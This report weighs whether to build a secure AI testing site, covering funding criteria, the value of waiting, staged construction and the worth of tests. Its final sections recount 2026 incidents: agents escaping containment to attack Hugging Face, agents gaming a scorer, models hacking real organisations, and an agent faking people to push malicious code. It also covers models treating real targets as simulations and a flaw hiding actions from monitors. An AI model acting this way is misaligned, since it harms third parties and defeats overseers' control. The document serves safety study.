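The funder can avoid this by asking whether each programme is worth more than the extra cost that it alone causes, and whether all the programmes together are worth more than everything the funder gives up for them. How much each user should pay is a separate question.

### When a second site is still worth having

A second site brings its own fixed costs, and the funder has to judge it by what it adds. If one site is worth 120 points and two are worth 170, the average is 85 per site, but the second adds only 50.

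The second site also has to displace better grants than the first did. With a budget of 200, funding the first site means giving up grants worth 46.2 points. Funding the second reduces grant spending from 140 to 80 and loses another 57.8 points. If the second site can reuse the first's design and code-signing system, and so costs 50 instead of 60, its loss falls to 46.9 points, about the same as the first's.

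Backup alone is unlikely to justify a second site at full price. If a site worth 80 points a year has to close for a tenth of the time, a spare recovers 8 points at most. It recovers less if the two sites use the same software, because a single flaw could close both. A long queue is a better reason. If the first site turns away tests worth 50 points, those tests plus the backup are worth 58 points, just enough to justify the second site. But the first site presumably takes the most valuable tests, so the ones it turns away would have to be numerous or unusually urgent to be worth that much.

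A second site may be worth more if it differs from the first. A cheaper site with weaker protection would spare researchers the delays of SL-5. They could test models whose weights are already public there, which would free the guarded rooms at the first site for work that needs them. A copy of the first site is therefore probably the least attractive option, unless the first is full.

### Weinberg's criteria for large and small science

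These methods all need an estimate of each project's benefit, and the people who know most about a project usually want the money for it. Weinberg, then director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, addressed this difficulty in *Criteria for scientific choice* (1964, first published in 1963). He complained that panels of specialists acted as judge, jury, plaintiff and defendant at once. They could say how well someone would do a piece of research, but not why the public should pay for it, so he wanted people from neighbouring fields on every panel.

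Weinberg proposed two internal criteria, which experts in a field can judge: whether the field is ready for exploitation and whether its scientists are competent. He gave more weight to three external criteria. Technological merit depends on whether the research serves a worthwhile technical aim. Scientific merit depends on how much it helps neighbouring sciences. Social merit is its contribution to human welfare and values, in which he included defence, health and international cooperation.

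Small projects could skip most of this assessment. Weinberg was happy for society to support research that scored zero on every external criterion, if it was good and cheap. He thought society had to choose only when science made serious demands on its resources. The grants example supports him, because a project that costs 1 displaces only the weakest grant, while one that costs 60 displaces many better ones.

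Weinberg gave high-energy physics low marks for its effect on other sciences and on human welfare, and said these would not bother him if the field were cheap. But he considered it "terribly expensive" because it used money and, above all, talented people who could have done more good elsewhere. He would have marked it higher if East and West had built a giant accelerator together. CERN, the European physics laboratory in Geneva, already let several countries share costs that were too high for any one of them.

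CERN's director-general, Victor Weisskopf, replied to Weinberg in *Two Open Letters*, an exchange between the two. He accepted all three external criteria but disputed how high-energy physics scored on them. He could not see how the field was remote from the rest of science, since it studies the particles that make up all matter. He added that most scientists outside his field had little use for relativity either, yet it would have justified even more money than high-energy physics was receiving. Weinberg answered that relativity had cost little, and that he did not object to cheap discoveries. He preferred a comparison with quantum mechanics. In 1926, the lack of a theory of the atom was holding up all of physical science, whereas in 1964 few fields were held up by a lack of results from high-energy physics.

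Both men had a stake in the answer. Weisskopf ran an accelerator laboratory, and Weinberg admitted that he was biased towards nuclear energy, which he rated highly. Agreeing on criteria turns a vague dispute about importance into a narrower one about which other work depends on the results, but their exchange suggests that it does not bring people much closer to agreeing on a budget.

Opponents of large projects have used the criteria too. In his letter *What Cost the Supercollider*, Cranberg cited Weinberg to argue against the Superconducting Super Collider, a $6 billion American accelerator. He argued that little evidence showed earlier accelerators had delivered the benefits their advocates promised, and he worried that this one would divert scientists from other work. Congress cancelled the project in 1993 after contractors had dug part of the tunnel, and the unfinished tunnel was of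 no use to physicists.

Bromley (2003), in *What Criteria Should Be Used to Establish Funding Priorities?*, turned Weinberg's approach into a scoring system. Bromley, a former science adviser to President George H. W. Bush, suggested marking research from 1 to 10 on six questions and adding up the marks, with different weights if necessary. The questions cover new understanding, effects on other research, new technology, national benefit, returns on existing facilities and closeness to the international frontier. He called the result a first approximation. Cost is not among the questions, so a project that costs 60 and one that costs 1 could get the same score. The scores can help estimate benefits, but the funder still has to choose a set of projects that fits the budget.

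Weinberg's question about readiness may be the hardest for a testing site to answer well, because it is unclear whether anyone can build to SL-5 yet. The site would do better on social merit if its results changed what governments or developers did.

The notes in *Criteria for scientific choice I, II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quote an example from Weinberg's second essay of a $200 million yearly budget for birth control in India. The money could pay for research into better contraceptives or for distributing existing ones. Weinberg argued that the research should compete for funding with distribution, since both serve the same end, and not with unrelated science such as the study of the genetic code. By the same reasoning, a government should compare a testing site with other ways of making AI safer, such as hiring testers or strengthening defences, even if the site's budget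 comes from an account for scientific equipment.

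## When to build: construction time, ageing equipment and the value of waiting

A funder that thinks a facility is worth its price can still put off building it. Waiting a year means losing a year of tests, but in that time the funder may learn whether it needs the site, which security level developers will insist on and which chips to buy. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known "option value".

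### Why waiting can be worth money

Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, explains option value with a factory that makes one widget a year forever. It costs $800 to build and nothing to run. A widget sells for $100 this year, and next year the price will move permanently to either $150 or $50, with equal chances. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, the factory's output is worth $1,100 on average. Building now therefore gains $300 on average, so the usual rule would be to build. But a firm that waits a year, and builds only if the price rises, gains $386 on average in today's money, because it avoids spending $800 on a factory worth $550 if the price falls. Being able to wait is worth the difference, $86.

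A firm that waits loses the first year's sales. If the factory cost less than $642, those sales would be worth more than the protection against a low price, and the firm should build at once. The argument for waiting also holds only if the firm can't get its money back after building and can still build later. Pindyck and Avinash Dixit later developed the theory in a textbook, *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994).

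McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, found that under reasonable assumptions a firm should wait until a project's benefits are twice its costs. An earlier version of the paper (McDonald and Siegel, 1982) applies the idea to a government planning a canal through Florida's Everglades wetland. The government can delay the canal but can't undo the damage from building it, so it should build only if the benefits exceed the costs by a margin.

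Their formula shows how fast that margin shrinks when waiting is costly. The investor should go ahead when the ratio of benefits to costs reaches e / (e − 1), where e is the positive solution of:

r = ½ × s² × e × (e − 1) + g × e

Here r is the interest rate, s² measures how much the project's value varies from year to year, and g is its expected yearly growth. With r and s² both at 0.02 and no growth, e is 2, so the benefits must be twice the costs. If the project's value instead shrinks by 5 per cent a year, the required ratio of benefits to costs falls to 1.19. A yearly chance that the opportunity disappears works like a higher interest rate, and a 10 per cent chance lowers the ratio from 2 to 1.33.

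Delay probably makes a testing site less valuable, because a test that would have changed how a developer released a model is worth much less after the release. Much of the spending is also hard to recover. Few buyers want a shielded room, and Pindyck notes that even new computers resell for well below their purchase price.

### When lateness costs more than waiting saves

The numbers in this example are invented. A site costs 200. Models have a one-in-two chance of becoming dangerous enough to need it, in which case a site that is ready in time is worth 600. Otherwise it is worth nothing. Building now therefore has an expected value of 300, or 100 after subtracting the cost.

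A funder that waits until it knows whether the site is needed pays the 200 only if it is. But the site then opens too late for some of the tests. If the delay cuts the site's value by 300, to 300, the funder gains 100 after paying for it. The need arises half the time, so waiting yields 50 on average, less than building now would, and the funder should build now.

A better choice is to spend 20 straight away on design and procurement. The site can then open sooner if the need arises, so the delay loses only 100. The gain in that case is 600 − 100 − 200 = 300. The expected gain is half of 300, minus the 20, which is 130.

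Without preparation, waiting and building now have the same expected cost if being late causes a loss of 200, because waiting saves the site's cost of 200 half the time and incurs the loss the other half. With preparation, waiting is better than building now only if the remaining loss is below 160, since the funder spends the 20 on preparation whether or not the need arises. Preparing is better than waiting unprepared if it reduces the loss by more than 40.

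These results assume that an unneeded site is worthless. If the funder could sell it for 60, building now would also yield 130, because the funder would receive that 60 half the time. So building early is safer when the site uses parts that other people want than when it is full of specialised equipment.

### How far ahead to build

If the need for tests grows every year, the funder also has to decide how much spare capacity to build. Manne (1961) studied this problem for pipelines, steel plants and highways in *Capacity Expansion and Probabilistic Growth*. One large plant usually costs less than two small ones, which favours building well ahead of demand. But spare capacity ties up money for years before anyone uses it.

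In the simplest version of the model, demand grows by the same amount each year. The owner builds a plant every x years, each large enough for the next x years of growth. If the cost of a plant rises in line with x^a, where a is below 1, the total cost of all future plants in today's money is proportional to:

x^a / (1 − e^(−rx))

The cheapest interval satisfies a = rx / (e^(rx) − 1), where r is again the interest rate and e is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718.

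Teaching notes by de Neufville at MIT reproduce one of Manne's graphs, in which the best interval is 6.75 years. The formula gives that answer when r is 10 per cent and a is 0.7, which means a plant twice the size costs 62 per cent more.

The formula gives very different intervals for a testing site's building and its chips. Suppose doubling the capacity of the guarded building raises its cost by only 23 per cent, because most of the cost of protection is fixed (a = 0.3, an invented value). The best interval between expansions is then about 21 years. Chips get only slightly cheaper in bulk, and if twice as many cost 93 per cent more (a = 0.95), the best interval is about a year. Nobody can forecast demand for AI testing 21 years ahead, so a sensible funder would build less capacity at first than the formula implies. The formula also assumes that equipment never wears out, which makes buying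 chips early look better than it is.

Manne's 1961 paper adds random changes in demand and a penalty for a backlog. *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice* (Bar-Ilan, Sulem and Zanello, 2000) adds construction time to a model of a firm such as an electric utility. The firm orders more capacity when its total, finished and unfinished, falls below a trigger level relative to demand. When construction takes one year, more uncertainty makes the firm wait longer and then build a larger plant. Uncertainty has much less effect when construction takes eight years, and can even make the firm start slightly earlier and build a smaller plant.

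This is probably because a firm that builds quickly can wait for demand to rise before building, while a slow builder that waited would be short of capacity for years. A testing site that takes 18 months to build is much closer to the one-year case, where uncertainty is a reason to wait. But the longest construction time at which waiting still makes sense depends on how much demand can change during construction, and AI changes faster than the demand for electricity.

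### How much AI changes in eighteen months

The Federation of American Scientists' CAISI+ plan schedules procurement to begin in the first six months, construction between months 12 and 18, and full capacity at "18+ months". A heavily guarded building is unlikely to be ready by month 18 if construction doesn't start until month 12, so 18 months looks like a minimum. The plan aimed for full capacity by early 2027. If the government started in January 2027, the site would open in mid-2028 at the earliest.

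METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of tasks that models can complete, based on how long a person would need. Its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published on 20 November 2026. According to reporting by The Information, relayed in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the newest models can complete tasks that would take a person about a work week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. In METR's first set of tasks, the doubling time was around seven months from 2019 to 2025 (METR, 2026).

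The table shows how long a task AI models could manage after 18 months of each trend, assuming they can now manage a week's work. It also includes a doubling time of four months, a round figure between the trends.

| Doubling time | Doublings in 18 months | Growth in task length | Longest task after 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 5 | 32 times | 32 weeks |
| 4 months | 4.5 | 23 times | 23 weeks |
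| 7 months | 2.6 | 6 times | 6 weeks |

The starting point is uncertain too. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66. The top of that interval is 13 times the bottom, a gap equal to about 15 months of progress at one doubling every four months. The uncertainty about a single model was therefore nearly as large as the progress a funder might expect over the whole construction period. One reason for the wide interval is that METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and had estimated the rest. The November update added longer tasks, but Kinniment and colleagues still say capabilities are getting harder to measure.

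In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that these charts greatly overstate what models can do in real work. Using Google's and OpenAI's own data, he calculates that models succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's tasks are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. He also argues that the length of task models can handle in real work is growing more slowly than those estimates.

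The data in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) partly support him. *Research acceleration* reports that agents' success on research tasks needing two to four hours of human work rose from 23 to 46 per cent between March and October. Agents that fail more than half of such tasks are a long way from reliably doing a week's work. However, success on tasks of four to eight hours reached 35 per cent in October, above the March figure for tasks half as long. If the mix of tasks stayed similar, the length of task that agents can manage at a 23 per cent success rate more than doubled in seven months. So even this evidence is consistent with the slowest trend in the table, and perhaps with a faster one.

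The pace of AI development could also change before a site opens. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), it estimates that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly.

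Suppose a government wants a site ready before models can do 26 weeks of human work (an invented threshold), and construction takes 18 months. If task length doubles every four months, construction has to start when models can do about 1/23 of that, or just over one week of work, so the government should start now. If task length doubles every seven months, it can wait until models can do about four weeks of work, which is more than a year away. In either case, preparation that cut the remaining construction time to nine months would let the government decide nine months later.

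Task length is only a rough guide to when a site becomes necessary, because models are much better at tasks where a computer can check the answer. When METR had models design new evaluations for its update, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A computer can often check whether a hack worked, so secure testing of a model's hacking skills could be necessary long before the model could run a research project.

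### Chips and tests that go out of date

Buying chips before the building is ready wastes part of their life. Ordering $40 million of chips 18 months too soon would waste about $14 million at Epoch AI's rate of 24 cents a year per dollar of servers. The builders need to know roughly how much power and cooling the chips will require, but the owner can wait until late in construction to choose the chip model.

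The chips' useful life after that is uncertain, with Epoch's estimates ranging from three to seven years. Chips might stay useful longer at a testing site than in a commercial data centre, because testers don't have to compete on price and older chips can still run older models. But developers write their software for the newest chips, so a tester who has to adapt a model to old ones loses time and may no longer be testing quite the same system.

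Test suites have gone out of date even faster than chips. METR released its first suite of timed tasks in March 2025, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It released a larger one in January 2026 and added much longer tasks that November, so each version lasted about ten months. The second was already too easy by February, when the newly released Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of its hardest tasks. At that rate, tests written while a site was being planned would need replacing before it opened.

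Replacing tests also gets more expensive as models improve, because the testers need people to do the same tasks for comparison. Having three experts attempt each of 30 month-long tasks would take 90 months of skilled work, or about $2.6 million for one suite at IFP's figure of $350,000 per person per year. Tests of judgement may last longer, since models still do badly on them, but people have to mark the answers. METR writes that it already skips some models because its capacity is limited. A secure building wouldn't relieve that shortage, so a funder should pay for new tests every year whether or not it builds one.

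### Building in stages

A funder could pay in stages, first for design, security approval and a power connection, then for the building's shell, and for chips only when the shell is nearly ready. The Federation of American Scientists suggests something similar. It calls the guarded core a "long-lead item" that needs planning immediately, and would use the Energy Department's computers in the meantime.

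In a version of the earlier example with a shell, the funder spends 20 on preparation and 90 on the shell now, and the other 110 on chips and equipment only if the need arises. Because the shell is already built, the loss from being late is only 20. The table compares this plan with the others for different chances that the need will arise.

| Plan | 5% chance | 30% | 50% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
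| Wait without preparing | 5 | 30 | 50 | 60 | 80 |
| Prepare, then wait | −5 | 70 | 130 | 160 | 220 |
| Prepare and build the shell | −86.5 | 31 | 125 | 172 | 266 |
| Build everything now | −170 | −20 | 100 | 160 | 280 |

Preparation is the best plan when the chance is between 10 and about 53 per cent. Building the shell is best from there to about 69 per cent, and building everything is best above that. A funder that starts with an estimate of 50 per cent should therefore prepare, then build the shell if new evidence raises its estimate by more than about 3 percentage points.

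Preparation also does fairly well by the standard that Fist, Khan and colleagues set in the Institute for Progress's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, which is that measures against the risks of automated AI research should cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if those risks prove unlikely. A design for a secure room meets that standard if other government departments could use it, but a finished SL-5 site that nobody needs does not.

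The building shell may become outdated faster than usual, because a shielded enclave built to the draft SL-5 standard may not satisfy the final version. A cautious funder could start with the parts that any secure data centre needs, such as land, power, cooling and a fence, and delay the enclave until the standard is final. Those parts would also be the easiest to sell or reuse if the funder abandoned the project.

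Renting the chips would pass the risk of ageing to their owner. But a security authority may refuse to release hardware that has held classified data or model weights, and an owner who might not get the chips back would charge close to their full price. The site could instead buy its own chips in batches. With 512 chips that last four years, it would replace 128 a year and always have some of the latest type. However, a large retraining job runs best on identical chips, and the site would have four kinds.

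Each stage needs a condition for moving to the next, agreed before the money is spent. Before paying for the shell, a funder might require a settled security standard and written commitments from two developers to bring their weights to the site. Before buying chips, it might require evidence that testers have work they can't do elsewhere. If developers refuse to bring their weights, the funder can stop after the first stage, having lost 20 instead of 200.

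### When stages turn into delay

Each of these stages also gives someone a chance to postpone the project. Preparation looks good in the example partly because the funder always builds when the need arises. A real funder might delay because it has a new minister or a frozen budget by then, or because it disagrees with its advisers about whether the need has arisen.

Suppose that when the need arises, the funder goes ahead only some of the time, and otherwise gets nothing for the 20 it has already spent. Preparing and then waiting still beats building everything now, but only if the funder goes ahead at least 80 per cent of the time. That is hard to achieve when the decision needs several approvals. If each approval has a 90 per cent chance, the chance of getting two is 81 per cent, and preparation yields 101.5, barely more than the 100 from building now. With three, the chance falls to 73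 per cent and the yield to about 89. This is a good reason to have few stages, but not to abandon them, since a funder that hesitates over a shell would probably also refuse to pay for a whole site today.

Vague conditions for building make delay easier. If the rule is to build once models can do a month's work, and the estimate for the latest model ranges from 5 to 66 hours, anyone who wants to wait can point to the lower figure. A firmer rule would set a date on which the next stage begins unless the funder publishes a reason to stop. The funder would have to set the money aside in advance and could not use it for anything else in the meantime.

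The reviews also have to come early enough. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a five-year authorisation for CAISI+ with milestones and an independent assessment after three years. That assessment could help Congress decide whether to keep a working site open, but it would come far too late to help decide whether to build one. If task length doubles every four months, it would have doubled nine times by then.

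Repeated hesitation can damage the project even if the money eventually arrives. Pindyck argues that governments that want firms to invest may do better to offer stability and credibility than tax incentives. A testing site also depends on investment by others. Builders have to keep security-cleared staff available, and developers have to adapt their software to the site's computers and work out how to move their model weights there. They have little reason to do this for a site that might lose its funding at the next review, and if they wait, the site will open later than its construction schedule suggests.

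## What better testing and containment would have changed in 2026

In the summer of 2026, models taking tests of hacking ability attacked the computers of real organisations, which gave funders some evidence about whether a secure testing site is needed. The testers had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, so they were relying on containment to prevent harm. Containment failed for different reasons in different places, and a secure building would have addressed only some of them.

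### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to turn a given software flaw into a working attack. The agents had no direct internet connection, but they could fetch software through a shared internal service that was connected. OpenAI reports that agents broke through this service on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

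The agents were trying to pass the test, and their main aim seems to have been to learn how the scoring software worked so that they could fool it. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and some of those may be impossible. Those 198 make up 22 per cent of the set but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised inside the shared service. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack.

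An air-gapped site would have kept the agents away from Hugging Face if the gap covered everything they could access. OpenAI already considered its test environment isolated, and a new building with the same internet-connected software service would have had the same vulnerability. The draft SL-5 standard's signing rule would remove it, but testers would then have to stock the site in advance with any software the agents might need.

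OpenAI could also have prevented the attack by stopping the tests earlier. By 26 May agents had used the shared service to reach the internet, and an internal team had noticed some of this activity. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm and responders traced it to ExploitGym, but the staff on call advised that the run could continue. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked the service offline. OpenAI found that agents had taken control of it, repaired the flaws it knew about and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Agents got out through a different flaw the next day.

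Stopping in June would have cost almost nothing. Repairing known flaws wasn't enough, because the models found flaws that nobody had found before. A developer can't check for those in advance, but it can remove the network cable, so this incident makes the best case of any in 2026 for physical isolation.

### The open connection at Irregular

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that models broke into the systems of three real organisations across six of those runs. The tests belonged to Irregular, a contractor that builds hacking exercises for developers. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left them with access.

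One model took data from a company that happened to have the same name as the fictional target. Another published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, and a third scanned about 9,000 targets before breaking into one company's application. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in records that its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

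Models from Meta and OpenAI also reached outside organisations during tests at Irregular, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). OpenAI (2026) describes much the same error, in which a model attacked a real website that had the same name as its fictional target. Meta confirmed that its Muse Spark 1.1 had exploited a weakness at a company it didn't name. The Information reported that the model also altered the company's internal systems, but Meta had not confirmed this by August, according to EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* (2026).

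Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* puts the rate of incidents at fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* reports that security experts criticised the company for leaving out the total number of incidents. The total matters because testers run so many simulations. At a rate of one in 10,000, a contractor that ran 5,000 simulations per model (an invented figure) should expect an average of one incident for every two models.

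An isolated site would have prevented all of these cases, but so would a working check that the tests were offline. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. Nothing was blocking the models, so they didn't need to find a new flaw to get out.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out what the company now asks of outside testers. They should verify the isolation before every evaluation, have the model try to escape under close supervision, and confirm that the task can be solved. They should also tell the model what it may attack and run a monitor that can end the exercise. If this work took ten full-time engineers, it would cost $3.5 million a year at IFP's figure of $350,000 per person. The CAISI+ site would cost about $136 million a year at the midpoint of its estimates, including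 instalments on the building.

A building without an outside line has one advantage over a checklist, because nobody can forget to disconnect it. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations, and people working to that deadline will probably skip a check eventually. The company thinks better use of existing safeguards could prevent most such incidents for now, but warns that this may stop being true as models improve.

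### AISI's tests on the live internet

AISI deliberately gave agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It ran 122 tests with seven models on two practice networks. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

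In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no real-world harm from any of the 19 actions, though it admits that several came close to causing harm and that avoiding it depended on someone being alert.

The activity began on 25 July, and AISI's general security monitoring detected it on 28 July. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. Finer limits on network access, which AISI already used in all its other evaluations, and a monitor built for this one both cost much less than a building. AISI thinks such a monitor could have flagged or blocked the actions sooner.

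A dedicated site would have prevented the incident only if AISI had agreed to test without the live internet. Irregular argues that some tests need controlled internet access because real attackers use the internet. One compromise is to allow only a few approved connections, but OpenAI's agents escaped through a service meant to do that. Copying the necessary parts of the internet into the site is safer, but someone has to keep the copies up to date, and an agent may notice what is missing.

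### Incidents during training

A testing site would have done little about behavior that arose during developers' own training. In May, OpenAI's agents were already looking for ways around their limits during training runs. OpenAI later reviewed the records and found that this probing had increased during part of the training of the model that led the attack on Hugging Face. Training had sometimes rewarded the probing, because an agent that got around an obstacle could complete its task.

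In September another OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). That month OpenAI also disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites over the summer. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reports that in one case the agents took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere. By late October the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

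Developers train these models on clusters far too large to fit in a site with 512 chips. Testers at a separate site could check whether a finished model tends to probe its surroundings, but by then it has had months to do damage. Preventing that requires containment in the training cluster itself and cleaner training tasks. Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month in April and flagged more than 10 per cent of the tasks for faults, including some that a model could pass by cheating.

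### What the pauses cost

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks, on its latest models intended for release. The pause lasted two weeks, and smaller-scale training continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. After the September incident, it stopped training and internal use of its most capable models for another 11 days and resumed on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

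Anthropic stopped all its hacking evaluations on 23 July and had restarted them by 31 August. It also paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks. The company had moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, but that effort began in April, so the July incidents didn't cause it.

The companies reported how many days or weeks these pauses lasted, but not what they cost. Suppose a new model would earn $10 billion a year (an invented figure). A two-week delay would postpone about $385 million of revenue, more than the $275 million at the top of the range for setting up CAISI+. The true loss would be much smaller, since revenue isn't profit, the idle chips can be used for other work, and a model released later may stay on sale later.

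A testing site would not have prevented all of that loss either. OpenAI spent the August pause strengthening its training systems, which it would have had to do anyway. It also had early evidence that Astra, its next major model, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability in OpenAI's safety rules, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. The outside investigation was cheap by comparison. Wijk and his two colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and used free access to its models worth about $400,000.

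### What a test is worth

The value of information from a test is the expected gain from the decisions that its result changes, so a test that changes no decisions has no value, even if the result is interesting.

Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that a new model would cause $50 billion of harm if its developer released it now. A delay costs $1 billion and gives the developer time to remove the danger. A test detects a dangerous model with probability d, and wrongly raises the alarm for 5 per cent of safe ones. All these numbers are invented. If the developer delays after an alarm and releases after a pass, the test is worth, in billions:

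value = 0.02 × d × (50 − 1) − 0.98 × 0.05 × 1

The gain comes from dangerous models that the test catches, and the loss from safe models that it delays.

| Detection rate | Value of test | Chance of danger after an alarm | Chance of danger after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | $0.64bn | 22% | 0.6% |
| 40% | $0.34bn | 14% | 1.3% |
| 10% | $0.05bn | 4% | 1.9% |
| 5% | 0 | 2% | 2% |

At 5 per cent the test raises the alarm equally often for dangerous and safe models, so it tells the developer nothing.

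The test is so valuable here partly because, without it, releasing the model has an expected cost of $1 billion (2 per cent of $50 billion), the same as delaying it. If the chance of danger were 0.1 per cent, an alarm from even the best test in the table would raise it to only 1.4 per cent. The expected harm would then be $0.7 billion, less than the cost of delay, so the developer should release anyway and the test would be worthless. The test would also be worthless if the chance of danger were 10 per cent, because the developer should then delay even after a pass. At that level of risk, a pass could justify release only if the test detected more than about 83 per cent of dangerous models.

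A secure site should get credit only for the detection it adds, since testers can already do a good deal without one. Each extra percentage point of detection is worth about $9.8 million per model, so a site that costs $136 million a year would have to add about 14 points if it tested one such model a year, or 1.4 points per model if it tested ten. Testers might well gain that much by retraining a model from its weights, though nobody has measured it. The $9.8 million figure assumes $50 billion of harm, and no incident in 2026 came close to that. A funder who thinks $5 billion is more realistic should value each point at less than a tenth as much.

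Containment also affects a test's value, because running the test can itself cause harm. If a test carried a 1 per cent chance of an escape that did $5 billion of damage, the expected loss would be $50 million. That would cancel out the value of the weakest useful test in the table, but less than a tenth of the value of the best.

### When a model recognises the test

Detection falls if a dangerous model behaves well whenever it recognises a test. Suppose a test catches 70 per cent of dangerous models that don't recognise it and none of those that do. If models recognise the test six times out of seven, the detection rate drops to 10 per cent, and the test's value drops from $0.64 billion to $0.05 billion.

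The evidence from Anthropic's incidents is more awkward, because the models there behaved badly while stating that they were in a simulation. In July Anthropic accepted that belief as the explanation. It withdrew the claim after a longer investigation, saying that it should not have relied so heavily on what the models said they believed. Its researchers reran Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident with altered evidence. Making it clearer that the targets were real hardly changed the model's actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model, shown the same evidence without the earlier reasoning, were much more likely to conclude that it came from a real system.

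Anthropic then built a simulated version of the incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 per cent of the time. The newer models always stated first that the environment was simulated, which was true this time. They might have stopped on a real network, in which case the test overstates the danger, or they might have justified the action in the same way there.

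False alarms and missed dangers both reduce the value of a test, but missed dangers reduce it more in the example. If false alarms rise from 5 to 30 per cent and detection stays at 70 per cent, the test is still worth $0.39 billion. Tests of skill are less distorted than tests of behaviour when a model believes it is in a simulation. A model that takes a network for a simulation still has to break into it, so the result measures its hacking ability unless it deliberately holds back.

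An isolated site would probably make a model more likely to recognise that it was being tested. Mythos 5 treated unfamiliar security certificates and the date, 2026, as signs that its surroundings were fake, and an air-gapped copy of the internet would contain many stronger signs. However, testers there could misjudge what a model believes without harming anyone outside. If they had the weights, they could also compare the model's statements with its internal calculations. Anthropic tried this with Mythos 5 and found only weak signs of a mismatch, so the method isn't yet dependable.

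### When a pass gives false assurance

Anthropic's pre-release audits did not reveal that its models would behave this badly. The company had never tested them on a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. It has since added one, but expects that other gaps remain.

A weak test can be worse than no test if the developer overestimates it. If the chance of danger in the example were 3 per cent instead of 2, a developer without a test should delay, at a cost of $1 billion. A developer that believes its test catches 90 per cent of dangerous models would instead release the model after a pass. If the test really catches 10 per cent, the expected cost is $1.4 billion, which is $400 million more than with no test.

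This is a fair objection to an expensive official facility, because a pass from it would carry more weight than one from a contractor, even if its tests were no better. Monitoring has the same weakness. Anthropic found that one kind of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. In October METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, reported a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told the two groups that it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

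Testers can guard against false assurance by measuring their own detection rate. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 faulty tasks, and in simulated tests the model broke out of its environment and attacked other systems. A testing site could mix models like this with ordinary ones, without telling the testers, and publish how many they caught. The rate would probably overstate the testers' ability, since a model that misbehaves so openly is easier to catch than one with a subtler fault.

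### Whether anyone acts on the result

A good test is useless if people ignore its alarms. OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings before the attack on Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Anthropic admits that its human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty training tasks as false alarms. In the example, the best test is worth $0.64 billion if the developer acts on every alarm, but $0.32 billion if it acts on only half. If it acts on one in thirteen, the best test is worth no more than the one that detects 10 per cent of dangers.

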